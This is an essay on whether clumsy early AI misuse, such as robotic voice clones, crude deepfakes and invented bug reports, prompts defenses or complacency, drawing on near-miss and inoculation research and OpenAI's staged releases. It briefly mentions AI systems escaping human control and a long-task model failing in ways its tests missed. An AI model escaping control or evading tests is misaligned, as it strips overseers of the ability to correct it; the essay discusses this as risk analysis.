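# Do crude early AI misuse incidents build defenses or breed complacency?

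## What counts as a crude incident, a defense and complacency

The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program that runs on nearly every phone and computer, used to have to sort through invented bug reports written with artificial intelligence (AI). Lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the AI-assisted reports have mostly been very good since March 2026. The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Victims reported losing $893 million to it that year.

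Much of the early misuse of AI was easy to spot: voice imitations that sounded like robots, videos with badly fitted faces, machine-written spam, and warnings about software flaws that did not exist. Better versions followed. In the time between, people may have used the clumsy versions as practice and built defenses. They may have learned to dismiss the threat and kept dismissing it for too long. Or they may have been right to stay calm because the threat was small. Which of these happened matters beyond fraud and spam, since some people who worry about much larger dangers from AI hope that a limited early incident will alert everyone to them.

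### Misuse and crude incidents

Misuse means a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Harm that a system causes against its operators' wishes is a separate problem. Researchers draw roughly this line. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study of 191 cases from media reports, excludes accidents and malfunctions, such as a chatbot making up facts when nobody intends to deceive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "misuse" only for cases where someone intends the harm and calls the rest accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) divides risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and broad effects on society.

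Junk bug reports only loosely fit the definition. A person who pastes a chatbot's output into a report form may only want the reward money, and may even believe the report. But Marchal and colleagues count deliberate use that "may cause downstream harm" as misuse, which is broad enough to include these reports. The maintainer also has much the same problem as the target of a scam, since plausible text that took the sender almost no effort takes the reader an afternoon to deal with. The accurate reports of 2026 are not misuse, but they matter here because an attacker can run the same tools and keep the findings private.

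A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. According to *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), a study of people's ability to detect synthetic speech, the word dates from the mid-2010s, when it meant nonconsensual pornographic fakes, and its meaning later widened. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made using a sample of that person's voice. A cloned voice on the telephone is therefore one kind of deepfake.

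A crude incident is a case of misuse that its target or an ordinary observer could detect with little effort, or that did little harm because the person behind it did it badly. Crude incidents can still be harmful. A sexual deepfake, for example, can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. If a fraudster makes an excellent fake and the bank's payment rules stop the transfer, the incident is not crude, because the harm was small thanks to the rules rather than the fraudster's poor work. Ease of detection depends on what people could spot at the time, since a video that looks ridiculous now may have fooled plenty of viewers when it was new.

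### Weak tools and undemanding attackers

Some incidents are crude because the tools available could do no better. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early attempt to forecast AI misuse, Brundage, Avin and colleagues showed that computer-generated faces went from obviously unreal to nearly indistinguishable from photographs between 2014 and 2017. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that a later change in the method for generating video removed the frame-to-frame glitches that forensic examiners had relied on. The FBI still describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips do not match the voice, or a cough is heard while the face stays still. This kind of crudeness is temporary, and anyone who follows the published research can see it disappearing.

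Other incidents are crude because the attacker didn't need quality. A bulk sender, for example, can profit from a handful of replies to a million messages. Better tools may not change these attacks, which can stay crude for decades even when good tools are available. They are therefore a poor guide to what a more demanding attacker could do.

One can tell the two apart by comparing the incident with what the best tools cheaply available to the attacker at the time could have produced. If the caller used a robotic voice when a free program would have produced a convincing one, the robotic voice was evidently good enough for the caller's purposes, or the caller was careless. If no such program existed, the available tools limited the caller. This comparison takes some guesswork, because outsiders seldom know what an attacker had access to.

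Marchal and colleagues found that most reported misuse between January 2023 and March 2024 required minimal technical expertise. This does not show that most misuse in those months was crude, because an untrained person with a good consumer app can make a convincing fake.

It also covers only reported cases. Marchal and colleagues warn that covert operations may go unreported and that the press may pay less attention to cases with less noticeable harm. These selection effects distort the record in opposite directions. Known cases look clumsier than misuse as a whole if the best fakes go unnoticed, but more harmful if journalists pass over cases that did little damage. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic evidence on the prevalence and severity of AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery as limited. Even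 the FBI, with its new count, cautions that many victims of investment fraud do not realize how far AI may have been involved.

### Four kinds of defense

A defense is a lasting change that makes later misuse less likely to succeed. A week of alarming headlines does not count, and a leaflet counts only if people behave differently after reading it.

Bernardi and colleagues sort society's possible responses by the point at which they interrupt an attack. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails, which trick staff into giving up access. A company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' names and contact details (they call this avoidance). It can make the attempt more likely to fail by training staff or using software that flags suspicious mail (defense, in their narrower sense). Or it can limit the damage after a break-in, for instance by having planted false documents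 among the real ones (remedy). The broader sense of "defense" includes the first two but not the third, because limiting the damage from one break-in does not by itself make the next attempt less likely to work.

Defenses also differ in who has to change, and so in where an observer should look for them.

A personal habit is the defense that requires the fewest resources. For example, a grandfather who gets a desperate call in his grandson's voice hangs up and dials the number he already has. Surveys are weak evidence for habits like this, because most people know the right answer to "would you check?". How people respond when a researcher stages such a call is better evidence.

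An organizational procedure is a rule that applies no matter who is on duty, such as a second signature on large transfers. The evidence of a procedure is the written record it leaves. After curl stopped paying for bug reports, for example, the project stated in its public security file that it offered no bounty, as Stenberg noted in his weekly email of March 13, 2026.

A technical filter is software that blocks or flags misuse before a person has to judge it. The evidence that a filter works is its measured catch rate, along with the rate at which it stops legitimate material by mistake. The test material has to be recent, because a filter that scores well on fakes from three years ago may still miss most of the new ones.

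A law that forbids some form of misuse, or obliges a company to act against it, counts as a defense once it is in force and somebody has used it in a prosecution or an order to remove material. Penalties come after the harm, but as Bernardi and colleagues point out, their main purpose is to deter people beforehand, and they can hardly do that if nobody expects enforcement.

These kinds of defense may arrive at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues thought defenses likely to prevail where the solution is visible, needs little new coordination and suits existing incentives. An email provider that loses customers to spam fits that description well, as does a company that can change its own payment rules within days, but a legislature does not. Individuals and small firms mostly have to wait for someone else to build protection into the products they use. If this is right, we can infer less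 from the absence of a law two years after the first crude incidents than from the absence of a filter.

All these signs show that a defense exists, but not that it stops the capable version of the misuse. People can build an elaborate defense against a kind of fake that attackers have since abandoned.

### Telling complacency from good judgment

Complacency here means preparing less than the available evidence warrants, because earlier incidents looked harmless. An office that skips training because it has no budget is underprepared but not complacent.

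Complacent people and people who have correctly judged a threat to be small are hard to tell apart for a while, because both do nothing. Asking them for their reasons does not help much, since both will truthfully say that the fakes are badly made.

The two groups differ in what they do once the misuse improves. "The fakes are terrible" is a good reason for calm only as long as it is true. People who base that view on evidence will drop it when the evidence changes and start to prepare, while people who have stopped looking will go on repeating it. In January 2024, curl's Stenberg compared most junk reports to the stupidest spam, but he wrote in the same post, *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, that better AI tools would come. He changed his account when they did, though he later estimated that a sizeable portion of users still believed the reports were made up.

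The test should count delay from when the improvement became visible to the person in question, which may be years after a laboratory first demonstrated it. A family that loses money to the first convincing voice clone it has ever heard of has not been complacent. The allowance for delay should also depend on the defender. A parliament may need two sessions to pass a bill, far longer than a household needs to agree on a password, so it makes sense to compare banks with banks and legislatures with legislatures.

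Slow reactions can have other causes. Brundage and colleagues observe that victims of a data breach usually can't improve the security of the company that leaked their data. They may be very alarmed and still change nothing. Inaction is complacent only if the defender had both the means to act and something to gain from acting.

The outcome alone does not show whether people were complacent, because a reasonable decision can still end in a bad loss and a foolish one can turn out fine by luck. If a fake boss asks a clerk for a transfer, and the fraud fails only because the clerk happens to phone the real boss about something else, the company has had a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. Its payment rules are as poor as before. If the tools improve and the harm does not grow, people who never prepared look sensible, and they probably were, unless they had ignored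 evidence of serious danger.

The test works only in retrospect, so people cannot use it to judge whether their calm is justified while the fakes are still bad. The nearest substitute is to ask what would change their minds and whether they would notice it.

### What each position predicts

The three positions make different predictions about the interval between the crude version of a misuse and the capable one.

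If early incidents build defenses, changed habits, procedures, filters or laws should appear between the crude incidents and the large losses. Defenders who saw more crude misuse should also be better prepared than those who saw less. Timing alone would not show that the incidents caused the changes, because people also prepare for other reasons. Brundage and colleagues, for example, were already warning in February 2018, based on research trends, that criminals could use synthetic speech to impersonate people. If the crude incidents prompted the defenses, defenders should have cited them, or the most exposed defenders should have acted first.

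If early incidents breed complacency, we would expect attention to fade, proposals to stall, and people to cite the old failures as a reason to ignore new warnings. Defenses would then arrive after a serious loss, and the people who saw the most bad fakes may be among the last to take a convincing one seriously.

The interval is also quiet if the calm was justified, so a quiet interval can't be used to tell the second position from the third. They differ on what happens once the capable version arrives. On the third position, harm stays low, either because existing defenses are sufficient or because attackers gain little from the better tools. If harm does begin to rise, people respond in time.

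The answer may differ by field. Email providers may have learned quickly from bad spam while lawmakers ignored bad face-swaps. The table gives rough dates for each case below. These are the latest plausible dates, because someone may well have done the same thing earlier without getting caught. The dates for faces are based on what research programs could produce, and the others on real-world use. In the election row, "capable" refers to the quality of the fake, not its effect on voters, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described real-world manipulation with AI as "not yet widespread".

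| Case | Crude version by | Clearly capable version by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes in politics and elections | March 2022: a stiff fake video of Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender | January 2024: robocalls in a clone of President Biden's voice | Marchal and colleagues, for the robocalls |
| Spam and phishing | 1990s: bulk email, long before AI wrote any of it | 2023: WormGPT, a chatbot that can write effective phishing emails | Marchal and colleagues, for WormGPT |
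| Computer-generated faces | 2014: crude images | 2017: near-photographic images | Brundage and colleagues |
| Voice-clone and video-call fraud | June 2022: FBI warning about job applicants whose lips and voices do not match | January 2024: a video call with fake participants costs the engineering firm Arup $25 million | *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, for Arup |
| Sexual deepfakes | Mid-2010s: the fakes that gave deepfakes their name | 2023: fakes made with freely downloadable models | *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*; Bernardi and colleagues |
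| AI-written bug reports | Autumn 2023: an invented report made with Google's chatbot Bard | March 2026: mostly accurate reports | Stenberg |

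## The case that early incidents build defenses

People who hold this view believe that societies learn to live with a dangerous technology mostly through contact with it. Weak versions arrive first, do limited damage, and show defenders what an attack looks like, giving them time to prepare before the strong version comes. Some also want AI developers to arrange this early contact deliberately instead of leaving it to criminals. OpenAI made an early attempt in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2.

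### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues a given piece of text), but released only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It feared that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. OpenAI released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

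*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, says the gaps between releases gave time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, says OpenAI also wanted the delay to allow time to check the model for bias, prepare against misuse, and let the public get used to such systems.

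OpenAI used the nine months mainly for research with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University showed people GPT-2 news articles that a person had selected as the better samples. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, though it had estimated that a detector in real use would need at least 99.9% accuracy. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 independently, so the delay could not have lasted much longer.

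If people had misused the August version of GPT-2, OpenAI might have withheld the final one. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but no actual cases. This doesn't prove that nobody misused GPT-2, since OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and spammers have no reason to disclose that they use it.

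GPT-2 is now often cited as a false alarm, but Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a reason for OpenAI's caution that did not depend on the model being dangerous. He told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intent but questioned whether all the fanfare was warranted.

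The staged release had some success as a rehearsal for developers, since Etzioni's institute and the company Hugging Face took similar approaches. It did much less to prepare the public. The detector was the only thing OpenAI reported from those months that came close to being a defense, and the company thought it too inaccurate to use alone. There was also no known misuse to learn from.

### Iterative deployment

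OpenAI later developed the idea into a general policy called iterative deployment. The company releases a model, watches how people use and abuse it, improves the safeguards and then releases a stronger model. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that this gradual approach lets people and institutions experience the technology, and governments regulate it, "while the stakes are relatively low".

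The best evidence that this works comes from GPT-3, the next model, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020. The company had prepared for political disinformation and had capped the length of generated texts, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company went on to stop hundreds of people trying to misuse the model, many for purposes it had not expected or had not expected to be so common. Some were advertising dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies. A trial showed that the length cap had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk. It changed how it detected and responded to misuse based on these findings.

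In this case, low-grade misuse showed that a forecast was wrong, and OpenAI cited the misuse as its reason for changing course. This is close to what we would expect if early incidents build defenses. However, the account is OpenAI's own, and these safeguards protect only its service, not freely downloadable models that people run at home.

OpenAI's account of GPT-2 has also changed. In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cited the 2019 decision as an example of "outsized caution", from a time when the company expected powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, lead author on the 2018 forecast of AI misuse and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting "the history of GPT-2 in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment (The Decoder). If he is right,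 iterative deployment originally included caution before any evidence of harm, and a company that drops this caution is left only with learning from harm after it occurs.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment. He wrote that society has to contend with each successive level of AI capability, and that this takes time. He added that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy.

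In July 2026, OpenAI reported that staff trying out a model built for very long tasks had run into failures that its tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The failures came from the model itself rather than from misuse, but the method of learning was the same.

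On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Their position is compatible with iterative deployment but relies less on it. A company can learn from incidents only if they are survivable, so the case for early exposure is weakest where recovery from the first serious failure could be impossible.

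### The adaptation cycle and the adaptation buffer

OpenAI's policy covers what a developer can do, while Bernardi and colleagues describe what everyone else has to do, as a three-step cycle. People identify and assess a risk, look for possible responses (avoidance, defense or remedy), then put the best ones in place and measure whether they work. The measurements feed into the next round. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep this cycle going.

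Incidents help most with the first step, though tests before release and data on how customers use a model can reveal a risk earlier. The later steps are often slower. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination. News coverage of a crude deepfake may improve shared understanding without giving regulators more staff.

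In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, addresses how much time society has to complete the cycle. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Governments there would start by guarding enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

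Toner doubts that anyone can keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands indefinitely. But there is usually a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do but most attackers cannot do it yet. Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer and wants society to use it to build defenses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses "defender's window" for a similar idea in cybersecurity.

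A hypothetical example shows the value of starting early. Suppose experts foresee a capability at month 0, it becomes widespread at month 12, and the defense takes 15 months to build.

| What starts the work | Work begins | Defense is ready | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast | Month 0 | Month 15 | 3 |
| A crude incident | Month 6 | Month 21 | 9 |
| A serious loss | Month 14 | Month 29 | 17 |

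The exposure is the starting month plus the building time, minus the month the capability becomes widespread (or zero, if the result is negative). Every month of delay adds a month of exposure. Defenders who respond to the crude incident are exposed for 8 months less than those who wait for the loss, and 6 months more than those who acted on the forecast. So the crude incident is useful only to people who ignored the forecast, which may be most people. The calculation also holds only if they build the right defense, since fifteen months of work on a filter for robotic voices would not help much against natural ones.

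To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay wide access and that researchers get better at forecasting specific dangers. In the example, a three-month delay would remove all exposure for defenders who started at month 0. But such delays can fail. Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on the company's own servers before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

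Toner also has doubts about the strategy if AI progresses very fast. If several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could defeat the strategy if a new technique suddenly made already public models much better at hacking, or if the operators of power grids and water systems could not modernize in time. Toner does not expect adaptation to work nearly as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

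Some of this may already be happening. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a wave of disclosures of AI-discovered security flaws. Writing for himself rather than the company, he expects the next dangerous capability soon and thinks the urgent projects will inevitably overlap. The table assumes that defenders can give one threat their full attention for 15 months. If the same few experts have to handle three threats at once, defenses against all three will take longer to build.

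### The lesson of the computer worms

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan base their optimism on how people responded to early internet worms, programs that copied themselves from machine to machine and caused billions of dollars in damage. Software makers improved their browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically and got better at distributing patches (repairs to software already in use). Companies also began paying bug bounties to outsiders who reported flaws. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers.

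Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience mainly because these measures work no matter who the attacker is or which tools they use. Restricting access to AI depends on a single barrier that one cheaper training method could break. They think restrictions can gain a few months at most, since freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If the capability in the example above became widespread at month 4 instead of month 12, even defenders who started at once would be exposed for 11 months. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the investment has to begin now. Someone less optimistic could use the same numbers to argue for delaying release.

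Their other example is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with malformed input until it fails. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because a company can test its own code more thoroughly than an outsider can. This is evidence that a dangerous tool can be public and still help defenders more than attackers.

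Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset" for a brief period, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think government action could plausibly have reduced the harm. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

There is good evidence that the worms caused at least some of the improvement. Bill Gates mentioned the previous year's highly publicized viruses in his January 2002 memo telling Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. But not every defense came quickly. Microsoft did not start its own bug bounties until 2013.

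The worms are a less convincing precedent for crude incidents, because an attack that does billions of dollars in damage isn't crude in the sense used here. The software industry mostly started work after a serious loss, which is the bottom row of the table. This history shows that the industry can recover from expensive attacks and come out stronger, but not that crude attacks would have been enough to make it act.

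### Inoculation against persuasion

Psychologists have tested whether a weak attack can prepare people for a strong one. William McGuire began this research in the early 1960s with an analogy to vaccines. A person who has never heard a belief challenged has no practice in defending it, much as a body that has never been exposed to a virus has no antibodies against it. McGuire thought that a weakened counterargument, paired with a rebuttal, would alert people that their belief could be attacked and give them material to defend it.

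In 1961, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested whether exposure to weak objections helps people resist stronger ones. They used widely accepted beliefs, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. On a 15-point scale, agreement averaged about 12.6 among people who read no attack on the belief and 6.6 among those who read a strong attack unprepared. Reading arguments for the belief beforehand barely helped (7.4), but reading weak objections with rebuttals helped a lot (10.3). In a companion experiment, this preparation also protected people against objections they had not read before. That matters for AI misuse because a convincing voice clone will not closely resemble the robotic one that came before it.

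Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues have applied the method to online misinformation. They use harmless examples to teach people to recognize common manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating or offering a false choice between two options. In a 2022 study, they showed videos of this kind as ads on YouTube. Viewers who answered a test question within a day were about 5% better on average at recognizing the techniques than people who had not seen the videos. The effect was modest, but each video lasted only about 90 seconds and could reach millions of people cheaply.

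The protection fades. In experiments that Rakoen Maertens, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues published in 2021, the benefit of an online game about fake news lasted at least three months when the researchers tested players regularly, but had largely disappeared after two months when they didn't. The same group later found that texts and videos can protect people for about a month and that reminders extend the effect.

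In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed earlier experiments on such games and found that players had become more suspicious of news in general, including true stories, but no better at telling true from false. That is a bad result for newspaper readers. It matters less for someone who gets a desperate call from a relative asking for money, because hanging up and calling back does almost no harm even when the call is genuine.

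An unplanned incident differs from the psychologists' weakened dose. The researchers choose an example that contains the technique they want to teach, explain it, and can repeat the lesson when the memory fades. A person who gets a robotic scam call has nobody to explain it. They may learn that scammers use fake emergencies to rush people into paying, which will still be useful when the voice is perfect. But they may instead learn that fake voices sound like robots, which will be useless within a few years and may by then make a good clone more believable. People may also take the harmless outcome as evidence that they are safe, as researchers who study near misses have found in other fields.

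A crude incident can still work something like an inoculation if somebody adds instruction and repetition. A bank can play the robotic call to its staff, tell them to ignore the voice and pay attention to the request, and repeat the exercise every few months. Most of the protection would then come from the bank's training. Inoculation research therefore supports the view that early incidents build defenses only where an institution uses them in this way. It offers little evidence about people who come across bad fakes on their own.

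### When defenses tend to win

Institutions are more likely to build defenses after early incidents when the solution is visible, requires little new coordination, and fits existing incentives, the conditions Brundage and colleagues set in 2018.

All of these conditions eventually held for the worms. Engineers knew how to fix the flaws, Microsoft could change Windows without anyone's permission, and angry customers gave it a reason to. A bank that is liable for fraudulent transfers is in a similar position, since it can require a call back to a known number and saves money if this works. For a rural hospital with outdated software, the solution may be just as clear, but the hospital depends on its suppliers and has to fund security upgrades from the same budget as nurses. Victims of sexual deepfakes are worse off still, because websites, police and legislatures all have to act, and few of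 them lose anything by waiting.

It is harder to know how much credit the incidents deserve when the fix is obvious and profitable, because a company might well have made it anyway in response to a forecast or a competitor's example. The incidents would matter most where defenders have the means to act but underestimate the danger, because a clumsy attack can show them that the danger is greater than they thought.

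## The case that early incidents breed complacency

A clumsy attack can also convince sensible people that the danger is smaller than they thought. A household that has come through three storms unharmed will tend to worry less about the fourth. People may dismiss a warning in 2026 because it was wrong in 2022, even if it has since become right. And if people mostly notice the attempts that fail, they can assess everything they see honestly and still underestimate the threat. Any of these effects could occur without the others, and the evidence for them varies a lot in quality.

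### Two ways to read a near miss

The best experiments come from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University, who study how people react to near misses. In a typical one, participants read about a hazard, usually an approaching hurricane, and decide whether to protect themselves. Some also read that earlier storms came close but, by luck, did no harm, while the rest read nothing about earlier storms. Both groups face the same hazard, so any difference between their choices comes from what they read about the past.

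In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) first asked people whether they would buy flood insurance. About 100 people took part, in three groups given different information, according to *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011), a news item from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Those who knew about near misses were less likely to buy, both among the general public and among people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, the researchers asked about evacuation and varied the stated probability of damage, and the near-miss information still had a strong effect. They concluded that people mistake good fortune for resilience.

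How people interpret the near miss also matters. Suppose a storm drops a tree on a neighbor's empty car. One family concludes that their street copes well with storms. Another remembers that the neighbor usually gets home around that time. The researchers call the event a resilient near miss if people think the system held, and a vulnerable near miss if they think they were lucky.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimated later dangers and took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this. The pattern held among people with different amounts of experience with hazards, and in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. Dillon, Tinsley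 and Burns (2014), in *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, examined what leads people to each interpretation, and again found that they made riskier decisions only when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

Both papers describe the vulnerable interpretation as encouraging people to protect themselves, but this seems to be mainly in comparison with the resilient one. Sandman (2014), a risk-communication consultant, summarizes the research as showing that hearing about a vulnerable near miss leaves people roughly as cautious as if they had heard nothing. In the first of two experiments in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either those who read about one with obvious damage or those who read about none. So stressing luck may cancel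 the false reassurance without making people more careful than before. If so, ordinary near misses can reduce people's caution more than they can increase it.

The resilient interpretation lowers precaution and the vulnerable one does not, which may be because they leave people with different memories. Risk depends on how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Dillon suggests in *Close encounters* that the memories near misses leave mainly change people's sense of how bad the event would be, while their estimate of its likelihood stays about the same. A storm that did no damage leaves no frightening memory, but one that crushed a car does, even if the car belonged to someone else.

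In the 2015 experiment, people who had read about a harmless near miss also felt more optimistic in general, which helped explain why they took less protective action. Their appetite for risk had not changed. On this account, repeating the odds to someone who has relaxed after a near miss will do little, because that person may already accept them.

*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a telephone survey of 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida, conducted over five days in 2019 while forecasts still showed that Dorian might hit the state. The hurricane turned away, and 255 of the same people answered again a few months later. Their average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.017). Their concern about the consequences of a flood and their estimates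 of its yearly probability and the repair bill did not change significantly.

This fits Dillon's view that feelings shift more than estimates do, but the drop is small. It may simply reflect that people worry more while a Category 5 hurricane is heading toward them than in the months afterward. Separating that from a near-miss effect would have required a comparison group that went through a similar scare and then got hit. The experiments show that near-miss information can change a decision made on paper, but they are weaker evidence of how much it changes what people do over several years.

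### When it makes sense to feel reassured

People are sometimes right to relax after a near miss. Sandman points out that the right response depends on whether they already know how often such events end in disaster.

Suppose a plant manager finds a fault in a storage tank and thinks it equally likely that faults of this kind blow up the tank half the time or one time in a hundred. After one harmless fault, the probability that it is the dangerous kind falls from 50% to about 34%. After five in a row, it is about 3%, so the manager has good reason to feel better. A safety engineer who knows from the records of many plants that the fault destroys one tank in ten learns nothing new about that rate from the same five harmless faults, and still regards each one as a chance of an explosion. The two can disagree about the same log while both reason well.

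Most people who get scam calls have no statistics on them, so they take each failed attempt as evidence that such attempts fail. This inference assumes that the fifth call is the same kind of event as the first. People can learn a lot about the voice software of 2022 from five failed calls made with it, but very little about its successors. They can reasonably relax about the kinds of attack they have seen, but they are mistaken to apply the same low estimate of risk to attacks made with a better tool.

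### From hurricanes to AI misuse

In a near miss, disaster was a real possibility and luck prevented it. Many crude incidents don't fit that description. A robotic voice that fooled nobody probably never had much chance of working, so a person who hears it and feels safe has not mistaken luck for strength. The experiments apply more directly to attacks that could well have worked, such as the one that failed because the clerk happened to phone the real boss.

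A 2016 bank robbery shows how a failed attack can breed complacency, though it involved no AI. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) describes how thieves tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank with fraudulent payment messages. An employee at Deutsche Bank noticed "foundation" misspelled as "fandation" and asked about it, which prevented the loss of about another $850 million. That outcome could reflect the alertness of bank staff or the thieves' poor spelling. A bank that took comfort from its employee's alertness would be relying on attackers to make spelling mistakes, which any chatbot can now correct for free.

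van Steen and colleagues sort near misses in cybersecurity by whether a person or a system stopped the attack, and whether they did so by acting or by failing to act. The Deutsche Bank employee acted. In other cases malicious software fails because the attacker set it up badly, or because the target's computers happened to be down. These are the closest to crude AI misuse, and van Steen and colleagues warn that relying on them can hide weaknesses and create a false sense of security.

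They also cite a 2025 study in which investors valued companies more highly after a near miss with ransomware (software that locks up data until the victim pays) than when there had been no attack. The investors seem to have adopted the resilient interpretation, but they may have been right, since a company that has just stopped an attack has shown that some of its defenses work.

The effect may well extend to threats from people, though most of the experiments use storms. Dillon and Tinsley count a terrorist bomb that fails to go off as a near miss. *Individuals' Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time*, by Dillon-Merrill, Tinsley and Shiffman, describes a project on how people perceive such attacks and how long those perceptions last.

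Hurricanes are also much less frequent than spam and bad fakes, so freezing rain is a better comparison in this respect. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, a 2026 study, compared households with different histories of ice storms that had caused little disruption. The modeled probability that a household had come to treat the risk as normal was 1% with almost no such experience, 17% with limited experience and 75% with repeated experience. Yet the study did not find a large decline in preparedness, and it warns against equating the pattern with simple complacency. Households may know what to do and reasonably infer from many minor storms that they needn't do more. Likewise, people who are tired of bad fakes may sound dismissive but still hang up on a strange caller.

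The storm research is a poor guide to AI misuse for two reasons. First, attackers change their methods, so someone who relaxes after a bad voice clone may face a much greater risk next year, while a resident who relaxes after Dorian faces roughly the same one. The same drop in caution could therefore do more harm. Second, a family knows whether a hurricane hit its house, but organizations can miss an attack for months. Van Steen and colleagues cite an IBM figure that organizations take an average of 181 days to discover a data breach, so some of the attacks they remember as lucky escapes may have succeeded.

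### The Lemoine effect

Near misses make people relax about something that happened to them or could have. A different problem arises when someone warns the public about a danger and is wrong at the time, which discredits the warning.

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Many people ridiculed him, and Google fired him the following month. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, named a pattern after him in *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and that others correctly dismiss it because the technology is not yet dangerous. When the technology improves, the issue is hard to raise again because society has learned not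 to take it seriously.

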